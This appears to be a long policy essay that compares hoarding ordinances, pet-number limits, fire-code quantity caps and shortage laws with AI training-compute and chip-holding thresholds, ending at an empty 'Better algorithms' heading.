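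Nationwide, municipalities knew of 6,054 cases over about five years and said that 2,437 of them, or 40.3%, had improved. The reasons they gave include guidance and help from relatives, but also the occupant's moving away or dying. The ministry had no comparison group of similar homes where officials took no action, so nobody can say how many of the cases improved because of enforcement and how many would have improved anyway. The table covers measures only in municipalities with ordinances, whereas the cases come from all municipalities, and one home may account for several measures.

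Improvement rates by prefecture show no sign that ordinances helped. No municipality in Nagasaki, Hiroshima, Nara or Fukui has a trash-house ordinance, yet Nagasaki and Hiroshima reported the highest rates of improvement, 79% and 71%, while Nara and Fukui reported 5% and zero. Some of these rates are based on very few cases (Fukui had seven), and towns may differ in what they count as an improved home.

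A better study would follow similar homes for years in towns with and without an ordinance. Porter and Hanson (2022), in *Council tenancies and hoarding behaviours*, note that hoarding usually recurs after the authorities deal with its results. The housing officers they interviewed in Norwich, England, wanted enforcement as leverage, especially where a tenant endangered others, but felt uneasy about telling people how to live.

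### How much is too much?

Houston's ordinance sets no maximum depth for piles, and critics can fairly call it vague. A criminal conviction under it can rest on an officer's opinion of what is reasonably likely to create a hazard. The required warning partly answers this objection, since the occupant should learn what is wrong before facing a fine, but two officers could still judge the same room differently. Hill told Governing that existing fire and building codes would provide a baseline and that police would handle each case individually.

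Another response is structured assessment, in which every visitor checks the same list. Larkin and colleagues developed such a list using the Delphi method, in which experts rate items separately, read one another's anonymous comments and then rate the items again. The 34 experts, from Canada and the United States, included social workers, code inspectors, housing staff and a firefighter or other first responder. Over three rounds, they rated how important it was for any professional, whatever their training, to check each possible risk in a hoarded home. The researchers accepted a rating once 75% of the experts agreed on it. The abstract reports 31 critical risk factors, but the detailed results list 23 as critical and 14 as important.

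Many of the items are precise. Main pathways should be at least 3 feet wide, a space heater needs 3 feet of clearance, and exterior doors should open to at least 90 degrees. These figures measure the space around a hazard or along an escape route, not how much the occupant owns. The experts also agreed on a maximum pile height of 4 feet, close to the number Houston's councilman wanted, but only 20% considered height critical to check. One commented that height doesn't matter unless the stacks are in the way of an exit or a usable room, and others cared more about whether the stacks might fall over.

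The list narrows an inspector's discretion without removing it. Some experts disliked the 3-foot figures and preferred "sufficient clearance", which would again leave the inspector to decide how much is enough. The ratings are also expert opinions about what to check and don't measure how often each risk injures someone. Just over half of the experts who finished worked in fields such as social work and occupational therapy. Most of the experts said that a safe place to sleep was not a priority for this kind of assessment, because some people choose not to sleep in their beds. Huntingburg's council was less cautious and treats a room too cluttered for its intended use as a violation.

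The best-known tool, the Clutter Image Rating, is simpler. It consists of nine photographs each of a living room, a bedroom and a kitchen, numbered from 1 for the least cluttered to 9 for the most. An inspector picks the photograph that most closely matches the room. Almost anyone can use it, but it measures only the volume of clutter. Larkin and colleagues point out that a very cluttered home could still meet basic safety standards. In Norwich, 33 of the 38 homes that housing staff reported scored 4 or higher, but the staff identified a fire risk in only 13.

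Liao and colleagues report that the picture scale is of limited use in Vancouver's single-room hotels, although inspectors there use it as their main tool. The scale shows three separate rooms, but these tenants may sleep, cook and store everything they own in one. The inspectors also check that the door opens to 90 degrees, but they don't assess whether the clutter interferes with the tenant's daily life.

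### Clutter and deaths in fires

If the volume of clutter predicted danger well, a rule could simply set a maximum score for it. Claims about hoarding and fire deaths often rest on a study by Lucini and colleagues, three American undergraduates who worked with Melbourne's fire brigade. They found 48 fires in hoarding homes over about ten years. These were only 0.25% of the city's residential fires, but ten were fatal, and they accounted for 24% of preventable deaths in residential fires.

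The brigade's records had no category for hoarding, so the students searched incident descriptions for words like "junk" and "clutter" and asked firefighters what they remembered. They call their count of 48 a significant underestimate. Large fires were easier to find, which probably makes the typical hoarding fire look deadlier than it is. But hoarding's share of all fire deaths could be too low, because the students may have missed some fatal hoarding fires. The Metropolitan Fire Brigade (2018) later reported attending an emergency involving hoarding or squalor every four to six days, including welfare checks and help for ambulance crews as well as fires.

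Hoarding fires spread beyond the room where they started more often than other home fires. Firefighters contained 40% of them to that room, compared with about 90% of residential fires generally, and 10% damaged neighbouring homes. But only 26% of the hoarding homes had a working smoke alarm, compared with 66% of households overall, and most of the occupants were over 50. Age and the lack of working alarms may explain some of the deaths.

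The students could rate the clutter in 26 of the 48 cases. Fires occurred at every level from 3 to 9 with no particular trend, and clutter blocked escape routes at levels as low as 3. A cut-off at 7, say, would have missed some serious fires. The lack of a trend doesn't prove that fuller homes are no more dangerous, because nobody knew how many Melbourne homes were at each level.

Laboratory tests support this. In 2014 researchers burned two mock bedrooms, one at level 8 and one at level 5, and Fire and Rescue NSW's *Hoarding fire behaviour research* concluded that the type and arrangement of the fuel mattered more than the amount. Piled clothing insulated the items beneath it, which stayed at or below 17°C while the gases in the room passed 1,000°C. But more material near a heat source made ignition more likely, and a larger load burned at its peak for much longer. Two test burns are limited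 evidence, but an inspector short of time would probably do better to check the heater than to estimate the volume.

### What the procedure depends on

This process works only if someone outside the home can tell that something is wrong. Weede didn't need to be told about the problem, because the rats were in his sofa. A data centre's neighbours may notice its noise, but they can't tell whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. A regulator would need reports from the operator, its staff or its customers instead of phone calls from neighbours.

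The procedure also takes time. Rot and vermin usually build up over months, so a 30-day deadline leaves the neighbours worse off but rarely leads to a death. The deadline is less suited to fire, because a stack of paper beside a heater can ignite on the second day, and emergency powers help only if an official knows about the danger. Computing can move faster than either. In theory, Colossus 2 could pass the European Union's training threshold in little more than an hour.

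Finally, officials can have the mess removed. Clearing the home next door to Weede filled a 30-cubic-yard bin six times, enough to cover its 1,600 square feet about three feet deep. For six months afterwards he picked up at least four dead rats a day from the shared front yard, but the source of the infestation was gone. A regulator could likewise order a company to switch off its chips. That would stop the computing, but it wouldn't remove a copy of a model that someone had already sent to another country.

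## When the law limits possession by number

Many American towns let residents pile up newspapers but limit how many dogs or cats they may keep. In a town with a limit of five, an owner who keeps a sixth cat breaks the rule even if the cat is clean, quiet and vaccinated. Pet owners have challenged these limits in court, and the judgments show what a legislature needs before it can restrict possessions by number instead of by their effects. Other laws regulate dangerous chemicals, or grain during a shortage, by quantity, mostly with better justification.

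### Pennsylvania: proof of a nuisance

The strictest judgments came in cases about junk. In March 1973 a health officer in Williamsport, Pennsylvania, visited George Kadash's land and found unlicensed cars with parts missing, a stove, a water heater and a furnace. A city ordinance made it unlawful to maintain a nuisance and listed storing junked vehicles as an example. A trial court fined Kadash $15, but the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania overturned his conviction in *Kadash v. City of Williamsport* (1975). The city had proved only that the junk was there, and its witnesses hadn't described any harmful effects.

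The Williamsport ordinance set no numerical limit, so the case is about an act trigger. The judges read the ordinance as requiring proof of a nuisance each time, such as rats breeding or a danger to trespassing children. Without that requirement, the ordinance would have been unconstitutional, because a hobbyist who kept old cars safely in his own garage would have broken the law. The judges wrote that something that is not a nuisance "cannot be made one by legislative fiat and then prohibited".

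Nineteen years later the same court applied this reasoning to a numerical limit. In April 1992 the borough of Carnegie, near Pittsburgh, limited each person or residence to five dogs and cats. Mary Creighton had about 25 cats, many of them strays. She testified that they were healthy and vaccinated against rabies. The building inspector told her about the limit, found about as many cats a month later and cited her. The ordinance allowed a fine of up to $100 for a first offence and forfeiture of every animal over the limit.

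In *Commonwealth v. Creighton* (1994), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania considered two powers that might support the borough of Carnegie's limit on cats. One was the power to prohibit nuisances, but an ordinance based on that power had to require the borough to prove that a nuisance existed, and Carnegie's ordinance did not explain why a sixth cat would be one. The inspector had testified to excessive odours and complaints from neighbours, but the judges thought this evidence was much weaker than that in earlier junk cases, one of which involved a rodent-infested lot.

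The borough also had a broader power to protect health, safety and welfare. The judges did not decide whether that power supported the limit, because the ordinance's preamble repeated those words without explaining what the limit was for, and the trial judge had not considered the point. They cancelled the conviction and sent the case back for findings on the borough's goals and on whether the limit was a reasonable way to pursue them. *Overview of Pet Number Restrictions in Municipal Ordinances* (Wisch, 2004) describes the court as having invalidated the limit, but the borough could still try to justify it.

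Carnegie had relied on an earlier case from Ridley Park, another Pennsylvania borough. Officials there went to court over a house with faeces on the floors, flies and a strong smell of ammonia in every room. A judge declared the house a public nuisance and ordered the owner to keep no more than four cats. The Commonwealth Court pointed out that Ridley Park had proved the nuisance before the judge limited the number of cats. The limit was part of the remedy and applied only to an owner who had already kept her cats badly. A regulator could likewise cap the chips of a company that had repeatedly failed to fix a dangerous condition.

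Carnegie may not have needed a cap on pets, because its code already had rules against the nuisances they cause. *Animals*, a chapter of the Borough of Carnegie's published code, has prohibited people since 1978 from keeping animals in a way that creates offensive odours or unsanitary conditions that threaten the public. A section from 1981 requires owners to manage the number of pets in a home so that they don't cause a public nuisance. The inspector's evidence about smells would have been more useful under either of these rules than under the five-pet limit, which does not appear in the published chapter.

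### Minnesota: a debatable connection

The Minnesota Court of Appeals made number limits much easier for towns to defend in *Holt v. City of Sauk Rapids* (1997). The city allowed two adult dogs per home, or up to four with a permit. People who already had more than four could keep them if every property owner within 100 feet agreed. Mary Holt, who ran a stud service and rescued Newfoundlands, had nine adult dogs when the ordinance took effect and twelve by the compliance deadline. She didn't complete the permit process or ask her neighbours for consent. She and another dog owner persuaded a district court that the limits were unconstitutional, but the appeals court reversed that ruling.

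Dogs were the most common subject of complaints at city hall, and the mayor had proposed the limits to deal with noise and smell. A veterinarian testified for the owners that a dog's size, breed and care also matter. The judges did not dispute this. They held that the owners had to prove that the limits had no substantial relationship to public health, safety or welfare, and that the city should win if the matter was debatable. The city did not have to gather empirical evidence before passing the ordinance, or show that the trouble came from homes with more than two dogs.

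On the same day, in the unpublished opinion *State of Minnesota v. Bev Schuler* (1997), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a three-dog limit in the city of Little Canada. Schuler and her husband had bred and trained dogs at home since 1969, sixteen years before the council voted for the limit. A council member had said that the city did not get many complaints about people with too many dogs. Schuler objected that three was an arbitrary number. The judges answered that she had not proposed a better number or a method for finding one. This demand is hard to meet, because someone can reasonably doubt that three is the right number without being able to calculate another.

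An ordinance can still fail this test. The Schuler opinion mentions an earlier case in which Minnesota's highest court struck down a limit on bacteria in raw milk because testimony had conclusively shown no link between lower bacteria counts and public health. A limit is therefore vulnerable if a challenger can prove that what it counts is unrelated to the danger.

Expert disagreement about the danger of a large stock of chips would hurt a regulator under wording like Houston's, but it would help one under the Minnesota test, because a debatable connection is enough to meet that test.

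In *Gates v. City of Sanford* (1990), the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld a limit of three dogs and three cats. After anonymous complaints, Sanford officials inspected the home of Josephine and Randall Gates and found that the couple kept it and their animals admirably, but cited them anyway for exceeding the limit. The couple argued that the city should have considered the type and size of the animals and the size of the property. The court replied that such a rule would be so difficult to enforce that it would be meaningless. The ruling spared the city the work of judging each household, but it went against a family that had done nothing wrong except own too many pets.

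### Why the courts disagree

The towns used different powers, which is part of the explanation. Pennsylvania boroughs have only the powers the state legislature gives them, and courts interpret a power to prohibit nuisances as covering only actual nuisances. Minnesota's legislature lets cities regulate the keeping of animals, so a city there can limit dogs without first calling them a nuisance. The towns' reasons also differed. Sauk Rapids could cite noise, smells and many complaints, whereas Carnegie's preamble gave only general aims.

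The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania has since come closer to the Minnesota view. Colby and Monica Woll kept fourteen dogs in a township whose zoning ordinance allowed six pets per home. They had no fence, and a neighbour testified that she couldn't sleep and had stopped eating on her back deck. In *C. S. & M. Woll v. Monaghan Twp, et al* (2008), the majority put the burden of proof on the owners and upheld the limit, even though the zoning officer could not explain why the township had chosen six rather than five or seven. Citing Holt, the majority said that speed limits are often arbitrary too. It added that arguing that more dogs would not make more noise went against common sense.

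The majority opinion doesn't mention the Creighton case. The two decisions are compatible because one concerned a nuisance power and the other a zoning power. Still, a Pennsylvania town would do better to rely on zoning. Other courts have mostly sided with towns. The Alaska Supreme Court, for example, upheld a three-dog limit in Wasilla. Wisch concludes that the only real constraint on such rules is popular opinion.

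These judgments are about what a legislature may do, and a lawful limit can still be a poor one. Wisch quotes a Pennsylvania judge who said in 1950 that three or four noisy, badly kept dogs could be a nuisance, while seven or eight quiet, clean ones might not be. No later case seems to rely on this decision, but the observation is correct.

The cases also show that a numerical limit needs clear criteria for exceptions. The Florida judges struck down Sanford's procedure for exceptions because it gave officials too little guidance on when to grant them. Wisch reports that Georgia's Supreme Court overturned a conviction for keeping eleven dogs on a small lot because the county had refused the owner a permit under a provision with no criteria. The unit of measurement needs care as well. Marion, South Dakota, allowed four dogs per household, only two of which could weigh more than 25 pounds. The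 state's highest court accepted this, while noting that a dog's weight changes with its diet and age. It said that a limit on "large" dogs without a specified weight would have been too vague.

Lawmakers must also decide what to do about people who already exceed the limit. Sauk Rapids let them keep their dogs if their neighbours consented. Little Canada made no exception for the Schulers' business, and the court held that the usual protection for existing land uses applied only to zoning rules. A holding threshold for chips would raise this problem immediately, because the largest owners have already bought millions of them.

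### Animal hoarding: numbers and neglect

Some states have laws specifically about people who hoard animals, and these treat numbers differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Humane Care for Animals Act* defines a companion animal hoarder as someone who meets four conditions:

- The person has a large number of companion animals.
- The person doesn't or can't give them the food, shelter, veterinary care and humane treatment that the Act requires.
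- The animals live in a severely overcrowded environment.
- The person can't recognise the conditions and their harmful effect on the animals and the owner, or recklessly disregards them.

The Act sets no figure for "a large number", but it still protects responsible breeders. A woman with forty healthy, well-housed cats meets the first condition at most. The definition doesn't create an offence, so a prosecutor must first convict the owner of neglect or cruelty under another section. The judge may then order a psychological evaluation for most adults convicted of neglect, but must order one for a hoarder, along with any appropriate treatment.

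*Never Enough* (Lee, 2017), a law review article on animal hoarding, welcomes the lack of a minimum number of animals in the Illinois definition of hoarding but finds gaps in it. One wealthy man neglected dozens of small animals, and officials found animal parts in his sink, but his house was so spacious that it probably wasn't overcrowded enough to meet the definition. Lee also finds it unclear whether the law works. In some neglect cases, prosecutors never mentioned the definition even though the defendant seemed to fit it.

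Hawaii's animal hoarding offence required both a minimum number of animals and neglect. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Animal hoarding* (2013), a person committed the offence by intentionally, knowingly or recklessly keeping more than fifteen dogs or cats, failing to provide them with necessary sustenance, and failing to correct the harmful conditions that resulted. A person could therefore lawfully keep sixteen dogs if they were well fed. The offence didn't cover starving fifteen dogs, although the ordinary cruelty law still protected them.

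Hawaii's animal hoarding offence no longer exists. When the legislature created it in 2008, it applied only to people with more than twenty animals; a year later the legislature lowered this threshold to more than fifteen. Lee says the reason for the repeal in 2015 is unclear. According to the legislative history, the offence had an expiry date from the beginning, which the legislature postponed once, from July 2011 to July 2015. The Hawaii Revised Statutes now mark the section as repealed on that second date.

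Requiring a minimum number of animals added little to this offence. A prosecutor had to prove neglect anyway, so the minimum only excluded people who neglected fewer animals, such as someone who starved a dozen dogs. Numbers make more sense for setting the penalty. In 2013 Hawaii raised second-degree cruelty to animals from a misdemeanour to a felony if it involved ten or more pets.

Lee also describes what can happen when officials enforce a number but don't check the animals' condition. Animal control officers told a California woman, Suzanna Youngblood, that she could keep no more than four cats in her home county. She moved more than ninety into a trailer measuring 7.5 by 11 feet, several miles from where she lived. They were malnourished and covered in excrement, and some were missing eyes. The limit hadn't reduced the number of cats and had given her a reason to hide them. A company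 facing a limit on chips could similarly move them abroad or divide them among subsidiaries, unless the rule counted all chips under common control.

### Thirty gallons of solvent

Fire codes are a much stronger argument for numerical limits. The 2021 edition of the International Fire Code, a model code that many American states and cities adopt with changes, sets a maximum quantity for each class of hazardous material. The most volatile flammable liquids, such as diethyl ether, have a basic storage limit of 30 gallons per "control area", a part of a building enclosed by fire-resistant construction. An inspector who finds 40 gallons of ether in an ordinary unsprinklered workshop doesn't have to show that a fire is likely to establish a violation.

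Quantity is a good measure of danger here because one gallon of ether is much like another, and more of it can produce more vapour and a larger fire. Household clutter is too varied for its volume to indicate danger in the same way. Ether can also catch fire with little warning. It may sit safely in its containers for years, and then a leak and a spark can destroy the building before an official has time to issue a notice, let alone allow 30 days to comply.

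The code adjusts the number for conditions that change the risk. Sprinklers throughout the building double the limit to 60 gallons, and approved storage cabinets can double it again to 120. The limit falls with height, because upper floors are harder to evacuate and to reach with hoses. On the fourth to sixth floors it is 12.5% of the ground-floor figure, or 3.75 gallons without sprinklers or cabinets. The code also limits how many control areas each floor may have, so an owner can't avoid the rule by dividing a floor into many small rooms.

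An owner can usually keep more than the maximum if the building meets the stricter requirements for high-hazard uses, such as those for construction, separation from other buildings and fire protection. The number therefore determines how much protection the owner must provide, whereas under a five-cat limit the owner must get rid of the sixth cat.

Measuring a dangerous stockpile is useful only if someone acts on the result. About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, sat in a warehouse at the port of Beirut for years before it blew up in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people. Lebanese officials had received several warnings about it and did not need a better measurement to know they should move it.

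### Hoarding during a shortage

During a shortage, keeping a stockpile can harm people who need the goods, even if it poses no risk of fire or disease. A warehouse full of surgical masks is harmless in an ordinary year, but keeping them there during a pandemic may leave a hospital without any.

Section 102 of the US Defense Production Act restricts hoarding only of materials that the president has designated as scarce or as at risk of shortage if hoarded. Nobody may accumulate these materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption", or in order to resell them above prevailing market prices. The section sets no numerical limit. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

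On 23 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump gave the health secretary the power to designate materials. Two days later the secretary designated fifteen categories of medical supplies, including N95 respirators, ventilators and surgical masks. Attorney General William Barr said the government was interested in people with warehouses of supplies, not in families with a lot of toilet paper. On 30 March, federal agents found a private stock that included about 192,000 N95 respirators. The government sent the supplies to medical workers in New York and New Jersey and said it would pay the owner pre-pandemic fair market value for them.

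A standard of reasonable need works well for a case like the 192,000 respirators, because officials can recognise without a table of limits that no household needs that many. It also lets a hospital keep far more than a dentist. The standard is harder to apply to a business that can plausibly use as much as it can get, and a leading AI company would say it can use all the chips it can get.

Section 102 is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress extended the Act's expiry date to 30 September 2026. The section isn't among the few provisions that survive an expiry. In August, the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) discussed a bill to revise the Act. Before citing the section as current law, a drafter should check that Congress has renewed it.

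India uses numerical limits for the same problem. Its Essential Commodities Act of 1955 lets the central government control the supply of listed goods, which it often does by limiting stocks. In June 2023, with wheat prices rising, it limited each wholesaler to 3,000 tonnes of wheat and each retail outlet to 10. Anyone with more had 30 days to get down to the limit. As its view of the market changed, the government cut the wholesalers' limit to 2,000 tonnes in September and 1,000 in December, although a tonne of wheat was no more dangerous than before.

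A flour mill could hold up to 75% of the amount it could process in a year, and this limit fell as the season went on. A mill able to grind 12,000 tonnes a year could start with at most 9,000, three times as much as a wholesaler. The formula turned reasonable need into a figure that both the owner and the inspector could calculate, which avoids much of the uncertainty in the American standard. Installed capacity is a better guide to need than the owner's ambitions, though an owner can raise the limit by building a bigger mill.

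The main objection to stock limits is that storage is often useful. Traders who buy grain at harvest and sell it months later ease shortages in the lean season, and a low limit discourages them. India's finance ministry made this argument in its *Economic Survey 2019–20* and concluded that blanket stock limits had neither lowered prices nor made them steadier. In 2020 Parliament restricted the government's power, allowing it to limit stocks of agricultural produce only after prices had risen by 100% for fruit and vegetables or 50% for foods that keep. The law then had both a condition trigger, based on the market price, and a quantity trigger, based on how much a trader held. Parliament repealed this change the next year, together with two other farm laws that had set off mass protests.

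### When a number is justified

These laws differ in how they define too much and in what an official must prove besides the quantity.

| Law | How it defines too much | What else an official must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's pet limit | More than 5 dogs and cats | Nothing under the ordinance, but the court required more |
| Sauk Rapids' dog limit | More than 2 adult dogs, or 4 with a permit | Nothing |
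| Illinois hoarder definition | "A large number" | Neglect, overcrowding and the owner's state of mind |
| Hawaii's offence, now expired | More than 15 dogs and cats | Neglect, harmful conditions and the owner's state of mind |
| International Fire Code | 30 gallons of the most volatile liquids, before adjustments | Nothing |
| Section 102, Defense Production Act | More than reasonable demand | That the government has designated the material |
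| India's 2023 wheat order | 3,000 tonnes for a wholesaler at first | Nothing |

Any numerical limit, like the one on newspapers, burdens some harmless people above it, such as the Gates family, and misses some harmful people below it. A condition trigger avoids both mistakes if an inspector arrives in time and judges correctly. A numerical limit is therefore justified when it causes few such mistakes, or when inspectors are likely to arrive too late or cost too much.

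A numerical limit leads to few mistakes when quantity closely tracks danger, as it does with ether but mostly does not with household clutter. Dogs are somewhere in between. Fourteen are very likely to be noisier than two, but the difference between three and four depends more on the dogs. A legislature that can't show a reasonably close connection between quantity and danger should hesitate to ban possession above a fixed number, even if a court would allow it.

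Inspectors come too late when the danger is hidden or the harm is sudden. The case for pet limits looks weak by this standard, because neighbours hear barking from the first night and a town can order the owner to deal with it before anyone is seriously injured. The case for limiting solvents looks stronger, since people outside the building may not know they are there and an explosion may be the first visible sign of trouble.

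The Florida court allowed a simple count because inspections are costly, but that reason is weaker on its own. A count saves the government money by restricting careful owners. The saving can also be smaller than expected, since someone still had to visit Creighton's house to count her cats. Counting is cheaper than judging only if officials can count without a visit, for example from sales records or a compulsory declaration, or if judging requires expensive experts.

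In a shortage, holding the goods is itself the harm, so the government can limit quantity without showing that a larger stock makes a later accident more likely. But it must show that there is a shortage and that the owner's stock makes it worse. It must also adjust the limit as supply changes, as India did with wheat, or use a standard of reasonable need instead. A permanent cap is hard to defend on this ground because the justification ends with the shortage.

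Computing power clearly meets the test of hidden danger. It is much less clear that danger rises with a count of chips or operations as it does with gallons of ether, or that one company's large stock deprives others of something they need. A drafter who is unsure can still use a number to impose a lighter duty, such as reporting. Mistakenly requiring a harmless company to file a report does far less harm than mistakenly making it sell half its chips, so a reporting rule can be justified by a much looser connection between quantity and danger.

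## What compute thresholds count and what duties they trigger

Most compute thresholds in force trigger light duties. A developer that passes one must notify a regulator, test its model or publish a safety plan, but it can keep training. Stricter limits on how many chips a country may import or a company may run have mostly failed or remain proposals. Export controls are the exception, because they can block a sale.

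| Rule | What it counts | Line | What follows above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting | Ended January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Rated speed of the machines in one data centre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Reporting | Ended January 2025 |
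| California's SB 53 | Training operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million a year | Published safety documents, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| US country caps | Chips exported to a country | About 50,000 H100s for most countries | No export without special authorisation | Withdrawn May 2025 |
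| US chip export controls | Performance of a chip, and its destination | Several | Licence | In force, often revised |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | A pause, then a federal charter | Bill, introduced September 2026 |

### Thresholds for training

Of the enacted laws, the European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. A developer that knows its general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption, so the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. Under the Act's timetable,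 these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them from August 2026.

The Act sets no limit on the size of a training run. The Commission can restrict or recall a model only if the developer breaks its duties or the model poses a serious risk. Officials use the compute threshold only to choose which models to look at first. A town could similarly inspect every apartment that holds more than a tonne of paper and then apply its ordinary rules about blocked exits.

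Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights (its learned numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which also restricts hoarding in a shortage, but used it only to demand information and set no limits. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

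California kept the 10²⁶ figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on its capabilities and intended uses. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not punish employees who report a catastrophic risk.

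Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use internally, including some that customers never see. These developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for ignoring their own frameworks.

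SB 53 gives California no power to stop a training run or switch off a model. Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would change that, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They include independent testing at every stage of training and release, and authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. A dangerous condition would trigger the shutdown power, as it does Houston's power to enter a home at once.

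New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed that June would also have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments Hochul negotiated dropped this ban, which was a condition trigger, but kept the quantity trigger for disclosure.

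### Thresholds for holdings, and a cluster that trains for 29 days

Biden's order also had a holding threshold. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast links. The order's two thresholds are roughly consistent, assuming 40% utilisation, the share of their rated speed that chips achieve during training. That figure is reasonable for a large run.

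10²⁰ operations per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster at the reporting threshold could thus take a month to train a model that reaches the order's other threshold. Training time is inversely proportional to the cluster's speed. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

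| Cluster | Rated speed (16-bit) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 29 days | 290 days |
| The order's reporting line, about 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

As the first row shows, a holding threshold can't fully replace a training threshold, because an owner with a tenth of the reportable capacity can still produce a model above 10²⁶ operations by training it for ten months. Whether capacity is reportable also depends on the number format. H100s work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 60,000 of them exceed the order's threshold in 8-bit but not in 16-bit. The order didn't specify a format, and a new rule should.

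The country caps came closer to limiting accumulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three groups and allowed most countries in the middle group a total equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Buyers could get more if the US government approved them as trustworthy operators, and allies such as Japan and Britain had no cap. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked. They also limited imports by country, so an American company could still have bought chips at home without limit.

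The older export controls are still in force. They are based on the performance of an individual chip, and an exporter needs a licence to send a powerful one to China and certain other places. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips of about the H200's class bound for China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the shipments to American customers, measured by total performance. This quantity limit changes with the market, rather like India's wheat limits. Washington changes these rules so often that a drafter should check the current text. Members of Congress want to put more of them into statute, for example through the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026),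 a bill from April.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. A halt would favour companies that already have large data centres, much as Sauk Rapids' consent rule favoured people who already had too many dogs.

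Treaty proposals are the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring countries to register and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster could not break the training ban in any useful time. However, inspectors would have to watch many university laboratories and small firms. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) instead proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of any running system at 10²⁰ operations per second. No government has adopted either plan.

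### Why regulators count operations

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, because it has to book the chips and pay for the electricity, but it doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the main early case for these rules, Heim and Koessler valued this advance notice more than precision. A regulator that hears about a run a month before it starts can ask for tests during training, while one that waits for evidence of danger may get that evidence only after the model is released.

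*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. A high compute threshold therefore excludes nearly all universities and small companies without a separate exemption for each. Outsiders can later check the amount of compute used, at least in principle, from records of the chips and how long they ran.

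Compute thresholds make sense only if more compute makes models more capable. The evidence for this is good but uneven. As developers increase compute, data and model size together, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but skills that people care about can appear much more abruptly. The law journal article gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps are largely an effect of how the tests are scored. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because either way it can't determine a model's skills directly from the amount of compute.

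The article concludes that a threshold should be a filter that leads to further scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler agree. On this view, a rule should not use compute alone to decide how much protection a model needs. This argument supports notification and testing well, but it gives much weaker support to a ban at 10²⁶, which would require some reason to think that models above that line are dangerous and those below it are safe.

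*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding identifies 10²⁶ operations as a level at which catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that used this figure and that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. A court would probably tolerate the figure, since the owners of fourteen dogs in Pennsylvania lost a similar argument against a threshold of six dogs.

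### What the count misses

#### Better algorithms

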